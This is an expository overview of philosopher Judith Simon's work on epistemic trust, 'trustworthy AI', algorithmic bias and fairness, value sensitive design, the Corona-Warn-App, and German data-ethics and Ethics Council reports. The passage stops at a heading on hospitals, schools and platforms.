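# Judith Simon on trust in AI, AI ethics and the German Ethics Council's opinion on humans and machines

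## Career and philosophical work on trust and knowledge

Judith Simon is a philosopher and professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg. Simon studies how people come to know things with the help of digital technology, and when they have good reason to trust that technology and the people behind it. After a master's degree in psychology at the Free University of Berlin, Simon worked in a bioethics research group in Berlin, then moved to philosophy and earned a doctorate from the University of Vienna in 2010. The German Ethics Council's profile *Judith Simon* lists research posts in Paris and Karlsruhe, the leadership of a Vienna project on epistemic trust (2011–2016), an associate professorship at the IT University of Copenhagen (2014–2017) and the Hamburg chair since 2017. Simon joined the Ethics Council in 2018 and became its vice-chair in 2024. The Council's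 declaration of interests, *Abfrage Interessenerklärung*, lists other advisory posts, including the European Commission's Onlife Initiative (2011–2012) and the German government's Data Ethics Commission (2018–2019). The vice-chairmanship ended in June 2026, according to the University of Hamburg's page *Prof. Dr. Judith Simon*, and that month Simon was appointed to the European Commission's scientific panel for the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence.

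These posts led to committee reports, interviews and philosophical papers. The reports are written collectively, and the interviews leave little room to work out an argument. Simon's philosophical papers are where she sets out premises and defends conclusions, and much of the vocabulary in the later policy work comes from them.

A parent who looks up a child's painkiller dose on a pharmacy's website and gives that amount places epistemic trust in the site. Epistemic trust means relying on another person, source or system for knowledge that one does not fully check oneself. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that justify such trust, here the pharmacists' competence and honesty. The site has or lacks these qualities whether or not anyone visits it. Reliance requires less than trust. For example, the parent counts on the measuring spoon to hold five millilitres but expects no goodwill or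 commitment from it. Pharmacists, a drug regulator, publishing software and a search engine that ranked the page above others all helped provide the dose to the parent. Together they form a socio-technical system, in which people, institutions and technology jointly produce a result.

The parent's case also raises the problem Simon starts with. Philosophers have usually defined knowledge as justified true belief, which suggests that people who know something hold the evidence themselves. Yet people know even their own date of birth only because someone told them. In a description published by the Austrian Science Fund, which funded the Vienna project, Simon calls this the "central dilemma" of epistemic trust: nearly everything we know seems to depend on the word of others, while philosophers still dispute whether believing someone's word yields knowledge at all.

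### Why knowing requires trust, and trust requires knowledge

In the article *The entanglement of trust and knowledge on the Web* (2010), Simon argues that trust and knowledge depend on each other. Simon's doctoral thesis, *Knowing Together* (2010), develops the argument at greater length, starting from the fact that nobody can test every premise. A researcher who uses a colleague's measurements has to stop checking somewhere, and at that point trusts the colleague, the instrument or the method. Simon adopts the philosopher John Hardwig's claim that trust is often more basic than data or logical argument, because researchers can obtain both only by trusting the people who supply them.

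The philosopher Alvin Goldman has described how a layperson can choose between experts by looking at their track records or asking further experts. One might object that these strategies let the layperson rely on evidence alone. Simon accepts that they work, but replies in the article that they also rest on trust, since somebody compiled the track record and somebody gives the second opinion. Her reply seems right as far as it goes. But in accepting the strategies, she also concedes that people can do a good deal to reduce how much they trust without examination, and the rest of her argument depends on this concession.

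People use what they already know to judge whether a source is competent and honest, and they rely on indirect signs when they cannot judge this directly. The historian Steven Shapin has shown that experimenters in seventeenth-century England believed gentlemen because a gentleman's income supposedly left him no motive to lie. Today's signs include university posts, journal names and ratings. Simon regards such signs as useful because they save time, but dangerous because they let prejudice in. Listeners may give a speaker too little credit because of who the speaker is, a wrong that the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. People can therefore err by trusting a source that does not deserve it or by refusing to trust one that does. Both errors presuppose the difference between trust, which is an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness, which is a property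 of the source.

Simon derives a duty of vigilance from this. People may begin by trusting, but they should watch for signs of dishonesty and incompetence. They need to balance trust and checking, since a research team that checks every result of every member loses the advantage of working together, while one that checks nothing lets mistakes spread. Readers cannot be vigilant if they cannot find out who wrote a text, how it came about or by what rule a program selected it. Simon therefore concludes that responsible knowing requires transparency about people, content and processes. This transparency is most needed on the Web, where readers often deal with strangers and with algorithms.

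### What a reader of Wikipedia can check

Wikipedia is a hard case for this argument because anyone may edit it and many contributors are anonymous, so readers cannot assess their competence or honesty. Simon argues that if people nonetheless have reason to believe what they read there, it must lie in the process: many people look at the same text, they can undo a bad change quickly, and the software records every revision. She calls trust based on this process procedural trust.

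Simon describes a limit of procedural trust in statistical terms. The process works well on average, but a reader wants to know whether one sentence is reliable at one moment, and someone may have changed it a minute ago. The reader can follow the article's references to outside sources, compare earlier versions on the history page, and see what editors have argued about on the discussion page. But none of these show whether an editor knows the subject or has a stake in it. A history with few edits is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the text is sound or that no one has checked it.

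Simon examines two tools meant to narrow this gap. Virgil Griffith, a graduate student at Caltech, built WikiScanner in 2007 after learning that the offices of US Congress members had been editing the members' own Wikipedia entries. It traced anonymous edits to the organisations whose networks they came from, and showed that many organisations had changed articles to suit their interests. WikiDashboard displayed the pattern of edits for each article and user, so that readers could notice a sudden burst of activity or a long dispute. But someone who keeps inserting an error and someone who keeps removing it produce the same pattern of reversals, and Simon thought the display might overwhelm ordinary readers.

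Simon therefore sketched something simpler, a traffic light at the top of each article that an algorithm would set to red, yellow or green according to the editing history. In the thesis, she then criticized her own proposal because readers who relied on the light would have to trust the algorithm instead of the article, and the choices in an algorithm are harder to see than those in an article.

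That difficulty grows with systems that combine ratings, links or purchases into a ranking. Simon argues that readers of a collaborative work such as an encyclopedia have to trust the contributors, their interaction and the finished text about equally. With a ranking, people mostly trust the formula, because individual errors should cancel out if enough independent people take part. The writer Clay Shirky called this "algorithmic authority". His example is the town of Khotyn, which is in Ukraine, though the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for a time placed it in Moldova. Someone who repeated the error from *Britannica* would feel less foolish than someone who got it from a stranger online, because others trust the encyclopedia too. On this view, authority is shared epistemic trust, and people had begun to extend it to Google's results. Most users either could not inspect the formula behind those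 results or could not understand it. Simon concluded that such users cannot be responsible knowers, however careful they are, and that designers have a duty to make their algorithms open and intelligible.

The argument supports the view that people need transparency to be vigilant. Simon's own material gives reason to doubt that transparency is enough, since many readers never looked at Wikipedia's history pages, which were open to everyone. Gloria Origgi, a philosopher with whom Simon worked in Paris, held that the structure of the Web draws users into trusting by default. *Do We Trust Blindly on the Web* recounts that Origgi also thought a more cautious attitude was possible and desirable. If Origgi is right about the default, publishing more information will not by itself change how people behave, and someone has to take responsibility for the environment in which they form their beliefs.

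### Who is responsible for what people know

In *Distributed Epistemic Responsibility in a Hyperconnected Era*, a chapter of the Onlife Initiative's book *The Onlife Manifesto* (2015), Simon discusses epistemic responsibility, meaning the duties people have in forming, passing on and enabling beliefs. She distinguishes between being responsible in knowing and making such responsibility possible. Individuals should accept challenges to their claims, offer evidence for them and revise them when new evidence comes in. Designers, companies and governments owe them conditions in which this is feasible. Simon's examples include open access to research, teaching in digital skills, and interfaces that let people see how a service profiles them. People can hardly judge how far to believe a personalised service if they don't know why it shows one item and hides another.

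The chapter is partly a criticism of European research policy. The European Commission was then promoting Responsible Research and Innovation, a programme for aligning research with society's needs. Simon found that its guidance dealt mostly with professional conduct, such as hiring and communication, and little with the ethics of producing knowledge. Simon proposed adding that knowing and acting affect each other, that knowers depend on technology as well as on people, and that relations of knowledge are relations of power. The list ends with "etc", which suggests that the practical side of the proposal was still undeveloped.

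For the theory, Simon turned to feminist philosophy of science. Lorraine Code had criticised the traditional picture of the knower as an interchangeable individual with no body, history or social position. Karen Barad went further, arguing from a reading of Niels Bohr that the observer, the instrument and the thing observed take on their definite character only within a physical measurement. Barad called this "intra-action" and concluded that agency arises within such an arrangement and doesn't belong to any one party. Lucy Suchman, who studied how people work with computers, likewise located agency in the relations between people and machines. In a search engine, for example, programmers write the code, companies run it and users shape the results by what they click, so no single party produces the ranking. The parties are far from equal, however, and Simon stresses that some search engines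 have become gateways that people can hardly avoid, with great power over what they learn.

If agency is spread in this way, everyone involved might blame someone else, and Simon asks whether talk of non-human agency gives people a "carte blanche" to shirk responsibility. Barad answers that acknowledging other agents increases human obligation, because it requires closer attention to who holds power. Simon agreed with the spirit of this but wanted a firmer distinction between accountability and responsibility, which she took from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. They define an agent as anything that interacts, acts autonomously and adapts. Such an agent can be accountable without having intentions, but responsibility requires them. A self-driving car may therefore be accountable for a crash, in the thin sense that the crash traces back to what the car did, but it cannot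 be responsible. Simon also distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility, as when a minister resigns over misconduct they knew nothing about. Taking responsibility is an intentional act that only humans "(so far?)" can perform, so it falls to them. The German Ethics Council later took a related view, using the term "human authorship" to mean that people originate their own actions and can answer for them.

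The claim that only humans can take responsibility rules out blaming the machine, but it does less to stop people from blaming a colleague, a supplier or the customer. Simon cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's work from the 1990s on the "problem of many hands" in computing, but the chapter has no rule for dividing responsibility among the humans involved. The claim also does not show that humans must take responsibility, or which of them must. To show this, one has to add that somebody ought to answer for the outcome, and that those with more power over it ought to answer for more. Simon's emphasis on power suggests the second premise without quite stating it.

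*Lessening the Burden of Individualized Responsibility in the Socio-technical World* (2015), a short paper Simon wrote with Irina Shklovski, a colleague in Copenhagen, came closer to a division. It examines the terms of service that people accept when they install an app. The provider has supplied the information, so formally the user has made an informed choice. In practice, users do not read the terms or cannot follow them, and often they can refuse only by giving up the service. After enough of these decisions, they stop trying. Providers can therefore use information to shift responsibility onto users, much as informed consent sometimes does in medicine. This corrects the 2010 article, in which transparency was supposed to empower users.

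Simon and Shklovski propose a remedy with several parts and acknowledge that the mildest is weak. PrivacyGrade, a website run by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, graded Android apps from A to D on their handling of personal data. It made the choice easier, but users still had to know of the site, consult it and act on the grade. Simon and Shklovski therefore also call for binding data protection law and for technical designs that limit what an app can do with personal data, whatever its user clicks. Data protection is narrower than knowledge in general, and the paper does not show how the remedy would apply to, for example, a misleading search result. But it does assign duties to particular parties, which the Onlife chapter did not.

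### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

All of this work applies the word "trust" to technologies, which many philosophers think is a mistake. Since Annette Baier's influential 1986 article, they have usually distinguished trust from reliance. As Politi (2022) puts it in *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs*, people we trust can betray us, while a tool can only disappoint us. Simon edited the standard reference work in this field, *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020). It covers the nature of trust, its place in knowledge, and trust in digital technology, with chapters by Naomi Scheman on trust and trustworthiness and by Karen Frost-Arnold on trust and epistemic responsibility. An essay in Data & Society's *Trust Issues* (2025) cites Scheman's chapter and argues, in line with Simon's thinking, that information is not trustworthy or untrustworthy in itself, and that what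 matters is how it circulates among people and technologies.

The dispute became political in 2019, when an expert group of the European Commission presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Thomas Metzinger, a professor of philosophy at Mainz and one of the group's 52 members, criticized the title in *Expert commentary*. He considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject but called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If an untrustworthy company or government acquires good, robust AI, he argued, it will just be more successful at behaving unethically. Metzinger inferred that the phrase served to develop markets and to make an investment strategy look ethical.

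*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) argues that people who keep using the phrase "trustworthy AI" risk assigning responsibilities to agents that cannot bear them. By contrast, Kelp and Simion argue in *Trustworthy AI* (2024) that an AI system can itself be trustworthy, and that the usual theories, which look for goodwill or virtue, model trust too closely on human psychology. Politi takes a middle view, holding that reliability is not enough for a system that enters into people's reasoning and decisions, because we also want it to be fair and explainable. This shows that we demand more of AI than of a hammer, but not that the demand is addressed to the AI, since we could equally address it to the manufacturer.

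Simon has a reply to Metzinger, but readers have to piece it together from several texts. According to the Onlife chapter, the things people trust online are usually compounds. Someone who books a flight on the Web trusts an airline, a booking site and the software that connects them, and could not separate their trust in one from their trust in the others. If "AI" means such a compound, including its developers, operators and supervisors, then it contains people who can keep or break commitments, and it makes sense to ask whether it deserves trust.

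Like Metzinger, Simon holds that an artefact alone cannot be responsible for anything. She would also count a sound program used by a dishonest company as part of an untrustworthy system, which is Metzinger's verdict too. They still disagree about the label "trustworthy AI", and Metzinger has a point, because it invites people to look for trustworthiness in the product. Other AI guidelines do not settle the matter. A survey from the University of Tübingen finds that they disagree about who or what deserves the trust. Some name researchers and developers, while others look beyond them.

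The reply also raises a problem for Simon's earlier language. Her 2010 thesis describes trust in algorithms and processes themselves, but honesty, one of its two main criteria alongside competence, does not clearly apply to a ranking formula. In such cases, what she called procedural trust looks like reliance on the formula combined with trust in the people who built and maintain it. One could keep the older usage by treating trust in AI systems and trust between persons as distinct notions with a common core, as *Keep Trusting* proposes. Philosophers have not agreed on any of these options. Durán and Pozzi's *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), which they describe as the first survey of the field, maps the competing positions.

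Simon's most direct statement on the guidelines is a chapter with Gernot Rieder and Pak-Hang Wong, *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI* (2021). It tests the concept against the philosophical literature on trust, then discusses the obstacles to achieving it in practice, both in what people can know about AI systems and in what morality requires of them. Rieder, Simon and Wong do not recommend dropping the term, and they end by arguing for a "trustworthy AI culture" that respects and protects foundational values. The word "culture" fits Simon's view, since a culture consists of what people and institutions habitually do, which no company can supply with a product. Simon and Rieder looked for trustworthiness in the same wide setting when they wrote about Germany's Corona-Warn-App that year. However, a culture always belongs to a particular group. In *Confucian 'Trustworthy AI'*, Wong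 objects that the debate has mostly worked with a thin idea of trust that ignores cultural differences. If so, it is still unclear whose values the trustworthy AI culture would protect.

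## Studies of big data, biased algorithms and a contact-tracing app

Finding out whose values a technology serves requires looking at particular technologies, as Simon did in papers on big data, biased algorithms and Germany's contact-tracing app. She wrote several of them with Gernot Rieder, whose doctoral thesis she supervised in Copenhagen. Simon and her co-authors analyse concepts, documents and cases, and run no experiments. Such analysis can reveal the assumptions hidden in a technology, but not how often the technology harms anyone.

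### Why officials turn to numbers

In the early 2010s, "big data" became a popular name for the huge datasets that phones, sensors and websites produce, and for the techniques for analysing them. Politicians took up the term eagerly, and the European Commission spoke of the "new oil of the digital age". In the commentary *Datatrust* (2016), Rieder and Simon argue that big data appealed so strongly to politicians because numbers protect officials whom the public distrusts.

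They support this with the history of objectivity. In seventeenth-century England, a gentleman's word counted as true, a role later taken over by institutions with professional standards. States were already collecting statistics, but the historian Theodore Porter found that for a long time the figures carried little weight unless senior officials used their judgement to interpret them. In the first half of the twentieth century, administrators came under pressure to follow fixed rules of calculation instead. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call the ideal behind such rules "mechanical objectivity", meaning that results should not depend on anyone's personal judgement.

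Better machines made this ideal easier to pursue, but Rieder and Simon, following Porter, put more weight on political pressure. Officials can defend a decision as a matter of judgement if the public trusts them, but they are safer pointing to a formula when they face audits and hostile questions. Strict quantification is therefore often a sign of weakness. Big data adds to the appeal because it is supposed to automate the analysis as well, reduce the need for experts and forecast what people will do. Rieder and Simon think it is no coincidence that the European Commission, whose authority both citizens and national governments contest, became one of the keenest users of quantification.

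This would explain why faith in data survives criticism of the data, because officials who need protection still need it after someone has found an error. But the Commission is a single example, which is weak evidence about motives. Rieder's doctoral thesis, *Big Data* (2018), examined roughly 120 documents from the Commission's website and found three main hopes: economic growth, cheaper and better public services, and policy based on firmer evidence. Only the last has much to do with justifying decisions. Rieder still counts the need for legitimacy among the causes, so distrust is probably one motive among several. A German version of the commentary, *Vertrauen in Daten* (2018), uses stronger language than the original. Its abstract calls the trust in numerical evidence "übersteigert", or excessive, where the English abstract has only "faith in numbers".

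### The claim that data can replace theory

Rieder and Simon's chapter *Big Data: A New Empiricism and Its Epistemic and Socio-Political Consequences* (2017), which is also part of Rieder's thesis, examines the belief that a large enough dataset reveals its own patterns, so that nobody needs a theory to interpret it. Rob Kitchin calls this belief "new empiricism". Rieder and Simon collected statements of it from company material, news items and popular books, and found four claims: that big data covers whole populations and not just samples, that the data speak for themselves, that they are free of human bias, and that they allow reliable predictions. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, for example, wrote in a 2013 book for general readers that "knowing what, not why, is good enough".

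Boston's StreetBump app, one of the chapter's cases, shows what is wrong with the first two claims. The app used drivers' phones to detect potholes. However many reports came in, few would come from districts where few people owned smartphones, and a city that treated the data as a complete map would neglect those districts. Noticing the gap requires some knowledge of who owns phones and who drives where, which is already a modest theory of how the data came about.

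Rieder and Simon mostly cite other researchers to rebut the four claims. Their own contribution is mainly about what happens when people believe the claims. If officials regard a score as neutral and complete, they have little reason to let anyone contest it. The people being scored can seldom inspect the formula, as with the search rankings Simon had discussed earlier, and a system that has learned from data may be too complex to understand even for someone who has the code. Code also changes constantly. Google was then altering its search algorithm some 500 to 600 times a year, so any inspection was soon out of date. Google also maintained that an algorithm produced its autocomplete suggestions without human involvement, which is the kind of excuse Simon had worried about in the Onlife chapter. Courts in different countries disagreed about whether the company was liable for the suggestions.

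They propose "epistemic vigilance" as the remedy. Like the vigilance in Simon's 2010 article, it depends on transparency, here about data and code, but it also requires the competence to interpret and challenge them. They add that law, codes of conduct, education and software design must all support it. Rieder goes a little further when summarizing this in the thesis, arguing that those who want trust should have to establish their trustworthiness first. This puts more of the burden on the provider than the 2010 article did.

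The chapter appeared before ChatGPT and other generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and some parts of its critique fit these systems better than others. The enthusiasts who thought theory unnecessary were more right than their critics allowed. Language models have learned grammar, programming and much else from enormous collections of text, without anyone supplying the rules. But people still choose the texts, the goal of the training and the kinds of answer to reward, so the results depend on human choices as well as data, which was Rieder and Simon's concern. Their point about opacity has become stronger, because what such a model has learned is stored in billions of numbers that even its developers can only partly interpret.

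The critique has less force where people can check a result without knowing how the system reached it. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, and a programmer can test a piece of code. Decisions about people can rarely be checked this way. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The critique still holds for the uses Simon concentrated on in *The dual sociality of big data practices*, in which data about people feed into political decisions that affect people's lives.

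### Where bias comes from and what counts as fair

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that helped US judges and parole officers estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that its predictions were about equally accurate whatever the defendant's ethnicity. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) start from this dispute in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* and go back to a 1996 classification by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. It defines a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and distinguishes three sources of such bias.

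Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers. A hiring program that learns from a firm's past choices will also learn the firm's past prejudices. Technical bias arises from the limits of the tools and from turning human matters into numbers. If the firm measures commitment by unbroken years of employment, it unintentionally disadvantages parents who took time off. Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, when society changes or the users differ from those the designers expected. A form that offers only "husband" and "wife" becomes biased once the law lets two women marry.

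Simon had already used this classification in *E-Democracy and Values in Information System Design* (2012), where she calls pre-existing bias the "Winner-type", after the political theorist Langdon Winner. In a famous article, Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over New York's parkways to keep out buses, and with them poor and black visitors to a public park. Bernward Joerges later refuted the story, arguing that Moses could hardly have allowed buses there anyway. Simon accepts the refutation but maintains that a design can have political effects even if its designer isn't prejudiced. She considers technical and emergent bias the greater danger in software meant to support democracy, because its designers usually mean well. The 2020 article repeats the warning for machine learning, where researchers have concentrated on prejudices already present in the data.

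A designer who dealt with all three sources would still have to decide what "fair" means. Simon and colleagues cite a count of more than twenty definitions in recent AI research. An invented example shows why both sides in the COMPAS dispute could have a reasonable argument. A tool assesses two groups of 100 people. It flags 80% of the future offenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags go on to offend.

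| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Future offenders | 50 | 20 |
| Offenders the tool flags | 40 | 16 |
| Harmless people the tool flags | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, which is close to Northpointe's standard. Yet a harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to receive one, which is the kind of inequality that ProPublica objected to. The difference follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is the share of offenders in a group, *d* the share of them that the tool finds, and *v* the share of flags that are correct, then

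false-alarm rate = *d* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With the same *d* and *v* for both groups, the false-alarm rates must differ whenever *p* differs, unless the tool makes no false flags. The designers could equalise the rates by giving up something else. If they held false alarms to 5% in both groups and kept 80% of flags correct, the tool could find only 10 of the 50 offenders in the first group, but 16 of the 20 in the second. A judge may want flags to be equally reliable for everyone, while a harmless defendant wants no greater risk of a wrong flag than anyone else. Calculation cannot settle which matters more, so someone has to choose. The figures for *p* can also be disputed, because courts record arrests and convictions, and police may watch one group more closely than the other.

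Simon and colleagues add that a well-designed tool can still do harm through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. They do not reject such tools altogether, because software can also expose and correct errors in human judgement. But they conclude that there are some decisions algorithms should not make, though they give no rule for identifying those decisions.

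### Whose values count in value sensitive design

Simon and colleagues recommend value sensitive design, a method that takes account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Friedman and others have developed it since the 1990s. It consists of three investigations, which designers repeat as the results of each change the others. In the conceptual investigation of a tool like COMPAS, designers would identify the values at stake and the people the tool affects, including defendants and victims, who never use it. In the empirical investigation, they would use surveys, interviews and observation to learn what these people care about and how judges work in practice. Judges might say they treat the score as one factor among many but follow it almost every time. In the technical investigation, designers would examine which values the existing software supports or hinders, and then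 work out how to build a version that supports the chosen ones.

This at least brings the choice between kinds of fairness into the open before a programmer makes it unnoticed. It does not determine who should choose. Friedman herself asked "Whose values?" in 1997, in a passage that Simon quoted in 2012, but the 2020 article criticizes the method only in a footnote. If interviews reveal that defendants and judges disagree, the designer still does not know whom to follow, and the client who pays for the software may well have the last word. In *Democratizing algorithmic fairness* (2020), Wong treats the choice as political and proposes a procedure of public deliberation.

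Simon returned to the problem a year later in a co-authored paper, *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021), which shows that even a conscientious designer may lack the power to carry out a decision. Some iPhone apps had been getting around limits on location data by working out users' locations from the network addresses of nearby devices. In 2017 Apple blocked access to these addresses, which protected privacy but also disabled apps that had used them to offer network services. Even if the makers of those apps had followed every step of value sensitive design, Apple would still have overruled them. Blockchains such as Bitcoin have no central owner, so a change needs the agreement of developers, the "miners" who validate transactions, and others, although core developers often have special rights.

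The method's proponents acknowledge much of this. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) list eight "grand challenges", including accounting for power, setting priorities among values and evaluating the method itself. Without such evaluation, it is hard to say whether value sensitive design produces fairer software than other careful methods would, which is a problem for Simon's recommendation. The better argument for the method is that it makes designers consider people they might otherwise forget.

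### Trust in the Corona-Warn-App

The public debated the design of Germany's contact-tracing app before its release. According to *The Trade-Off Between Security and Freedom*, the app started on 16 June 2020, the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, had commissioned it, and anyone could read its source code. It recorded encounters between phones to warn people who had been near someone infected. The main dispute was whether a central server or the phones themselves should hold and compare these records. A central server could give epidemiologists more information, but people would have to trust whoever ran it. *Early Perceptions of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps in German-Speaking Countries* reports that newspapers covered the developers' arguments about storage and also discussed whether use should be voluntary. The released app was voluntary and decentralised.

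In *Trusting the Corona-Warn-App?* (2021), Simon and Rieder use this debate as a case study of trust and trustworthiness. They argue that trust is desirable only when it is deserved. A government that merely wants more downloads can try to win trust by advertising, but to deserve it, those responsible have to make the app safe and useful and let others check that it is. Simon and Rieder also make explicit a point that Simon's earlier writings had only implied, that people can properly trust only the whole arrangement of humans and artefacts, not just the technology. For the app, this arrangement included Apple and Google, whose operating systems it ran on, so the power that Jacobs and colleagues describe extended to a public health project too.

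Surveys can measure whether people trust an app, but not whether the app is trustworthy. *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* found that trust in the app's security played a crucial role in whether Germans used it. The paper also suggests that trust in the relevant authorities can substitute for knowledge about a technology. In Simon and Rieder's view, this is good only if the authorities are trustworthy.

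Simon and Rieder further argue that trust comes in degrees and has both moral and epistemic components, which helps make sense of another result. A year after the launch, the political scientist Simon Munzert and a survey company questioned 2,099 smartphone users, and half agreed that they did not believe the app was useful, according to the Hertie School's *Simon Munzert says more education needed for uptake*. Someone could thus trust the developers not to misuse the data and still doubt that the warnings worked. *Never ever or no matter what* (2021) notes that privacy had dominated the public debate, and open code and decentralised storage responded mainly to that concern. Simon and Rieder conclude that everyone involved in the app's development and the public debate has epistemic and moral duties. For journalists, this would mean asking as persistently about whether the app could interrupt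 chains of infection as about where it stored its data.

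## Reports of the Data Ethics Commission and the German Ethics Council

Simon and Rieder could only argue for such duties, but as a member of the Data Ethics Commission and the German Ethics Council, Simon helped make recommendations directly to the government and parliament. She was one of many members, and their reports contain what they were prepared to publish together, without identifying who wrote which sentence or what anyone conceded. The best evidence of her own views is in passages that repeat something she had already argued elsewhere or that she presented in public.

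### A scale of risk for algorithms

The German government set up the sixteen-member Data Ethics Commission in 2018 to propose rules for data and algorithms. Its final report, *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission* (2019), ranks algorithmic systems on five levels by the harm they could do. Levels 3 and 4 each add to the requirements of the level below.

| Level | Potential for harm | Recommended measures | Closest category in the AI Act |
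|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or very little | No special measures | Minimal risk |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, later checks | Transparency duties |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Approval before use | High risk |
| 4 | Serious | Continuous monitoring by regulators | High risk |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban | Prohibited practices |

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, only roughly matches the Data Ethics Commission's categories. Under the Act, a system usually counts as high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, and most providers assess their own systems. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for which the Data Ethics Commission had no category.

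Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, warned of overregulation. Its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020) complains that the Commission saw potential for harm even in the algorithm of a drinks machine, although the Commission had put the drinks machine on level 1, where no special rules apply. An expert quoted in the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* raised a better objection, that a single European regulation for all sectors might remain very abstract.

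### Why the Ethics Council reserves action for people

The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) examines four sectors separately: medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, the German parliament, had asked in October 2020 for an opinion on the ethics of relations between humans and machines. According to *KI Im Klassenzimmer* (Simon, 2023), the slides for a Council webinar, the working group finished the content of the 287-page text in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The published opinion mentions ChatGPT but mostly analyses older uses of AI, such as scoring people or ranking posts.

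The Council published the opinion in the name of all its 24 members. The launch statements by Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon (2023), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, give some idea of who represented which part. Alena Buyx, the chair, introduced Simon and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin as spokespersons of the working group. Nida-Rümelin presented the philosophical foundations, and Simon presented the relations between humans and technology, public administration, and the themes common to all four sectors.

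In the foundations of its opinion, the German Ethics Council defines action narrowly as purposive, intentional and controlled. Software changes the world but has no intentions of its own, so in this sense it does not act. Only someone who can act can bear moral responsibility, which therefore stays with the people who develop, buy and use the software. The Council also holds that software lacks reason. Theoretical reason, which aims at knowledge, requires understanding what words refer to outside language. Practical reason, which aims at a responsible and coherent way of life, requires empathy, the weighing of conflicting values and the ability to justify one's judgements, among other things. The Council regards these abilities as interconnected and dependent on a human body and a shared culture, so a program that imitated some of them would still lack reason.

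In her earlier Onlife chapter, Simon used Floridi and Sanders's wider notion of an agent, which does not require intentions. The Council advises against such wider notions because they would inflate the idea of an actor. On both approaches only humans can be responsible, but the difference is a reason not to read the Council's philosophical chapter as Simon's own position. That chapter is closer to the views of Nida-Rümelin, who had defended a "digital humanism" in a 2018 book with Nathalie Weidenfeld.

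### Expansion, diminishment and replacement

Simon began her part of the presentation by observing that people develop technologies for a purpose, and that these technologies then change what people can do. The Council therefore asks how far a machine replaces people in a task, and whether this expands or diminishes their options for action and their human authorship. Replacement is usually deliberate, but diminishment can happen gradually and unintentionally, as when people lose a skill they no longer practise. The Council also asks who is affected and how, because a system may give one group more options and another fewer.

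The Council discusses AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts an unemployed person's prospects of finding work again. If an adviser uses such a forecast to decide who gets a place on a training course, the data may help by correcting a mistaken first impression. But a jobseeker with a poor forecast may lose both the place and the conversation in which they and the adviser would have worked out what help was needed. The Council considers this conversation part of the help, since it can show people that they have some influence over their situation. Critics accused AMAS of putting a restrictive budget policy before individual need. If they are right, the system expanded the authority's options and diminished those of the people with the least power.

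The test shows this conflict but does not resolve it. The Council asks for special care for disadvantaged groups but does not say how much an authority's gain may count against a jobseeker's loss.

Formally, the adviser still makes the decision. But automation bias can lead an adviser to accept every forecast unchecked, which in effect hands the decision to the software. Euro Security's *We insist that people continue to have the last word* quotes Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology in the same working group, who, like Simon, called automation bias a particular concern.

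The Council suggests examining whether officials should have to justify following a recommendation instead of departing from it. Normally, an official who overrules the software has to explain the decision if things go wrong, while one who agrees can point to the software. Simon and Rieder had described the same incentive in *Datatrust*, where officials whom the public distrusts rely on numbers for protection. Reversing the duty would make agreeing take some effort. However, the Council was right to propose only an examination, because busy officials might paste in a standard paragraph, and if they wrote real reasons, the authority would lose some of the time it had hoped to save. An official might also depart from a sound recommendation just to avoid the paperwork.

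Simon's own example at the launch was software that predicts with 99% probability that a person will offend. Even then, she argued, we can never know whether the person in front of us belongs to the other 1%. Among 1,000 people with that score, ten would not offend, and we could not tell from the score which ten.

This is true, but it applies to human judgement as well. A judge who relies on experience cannot identify the ten either, and would probably be wrong about many more. To show that nobody should lose their freedom because of a prediction, the argument must also assume that people have rights which better overall consequences cannot override. The German Ethics Council provides this premise elsewhere in the opinion, where it points out that under German law, weighing consequences is never enough to determine what is lawful. How much the 1% matters also depends on what the authorities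 do with the prediction. The Council sees advantages in algorithmic support when social workers assess whether a child is in danger, where a false alarm may lead to a visit and a missed case to serious harm.

### Hospitals, schools and platforms

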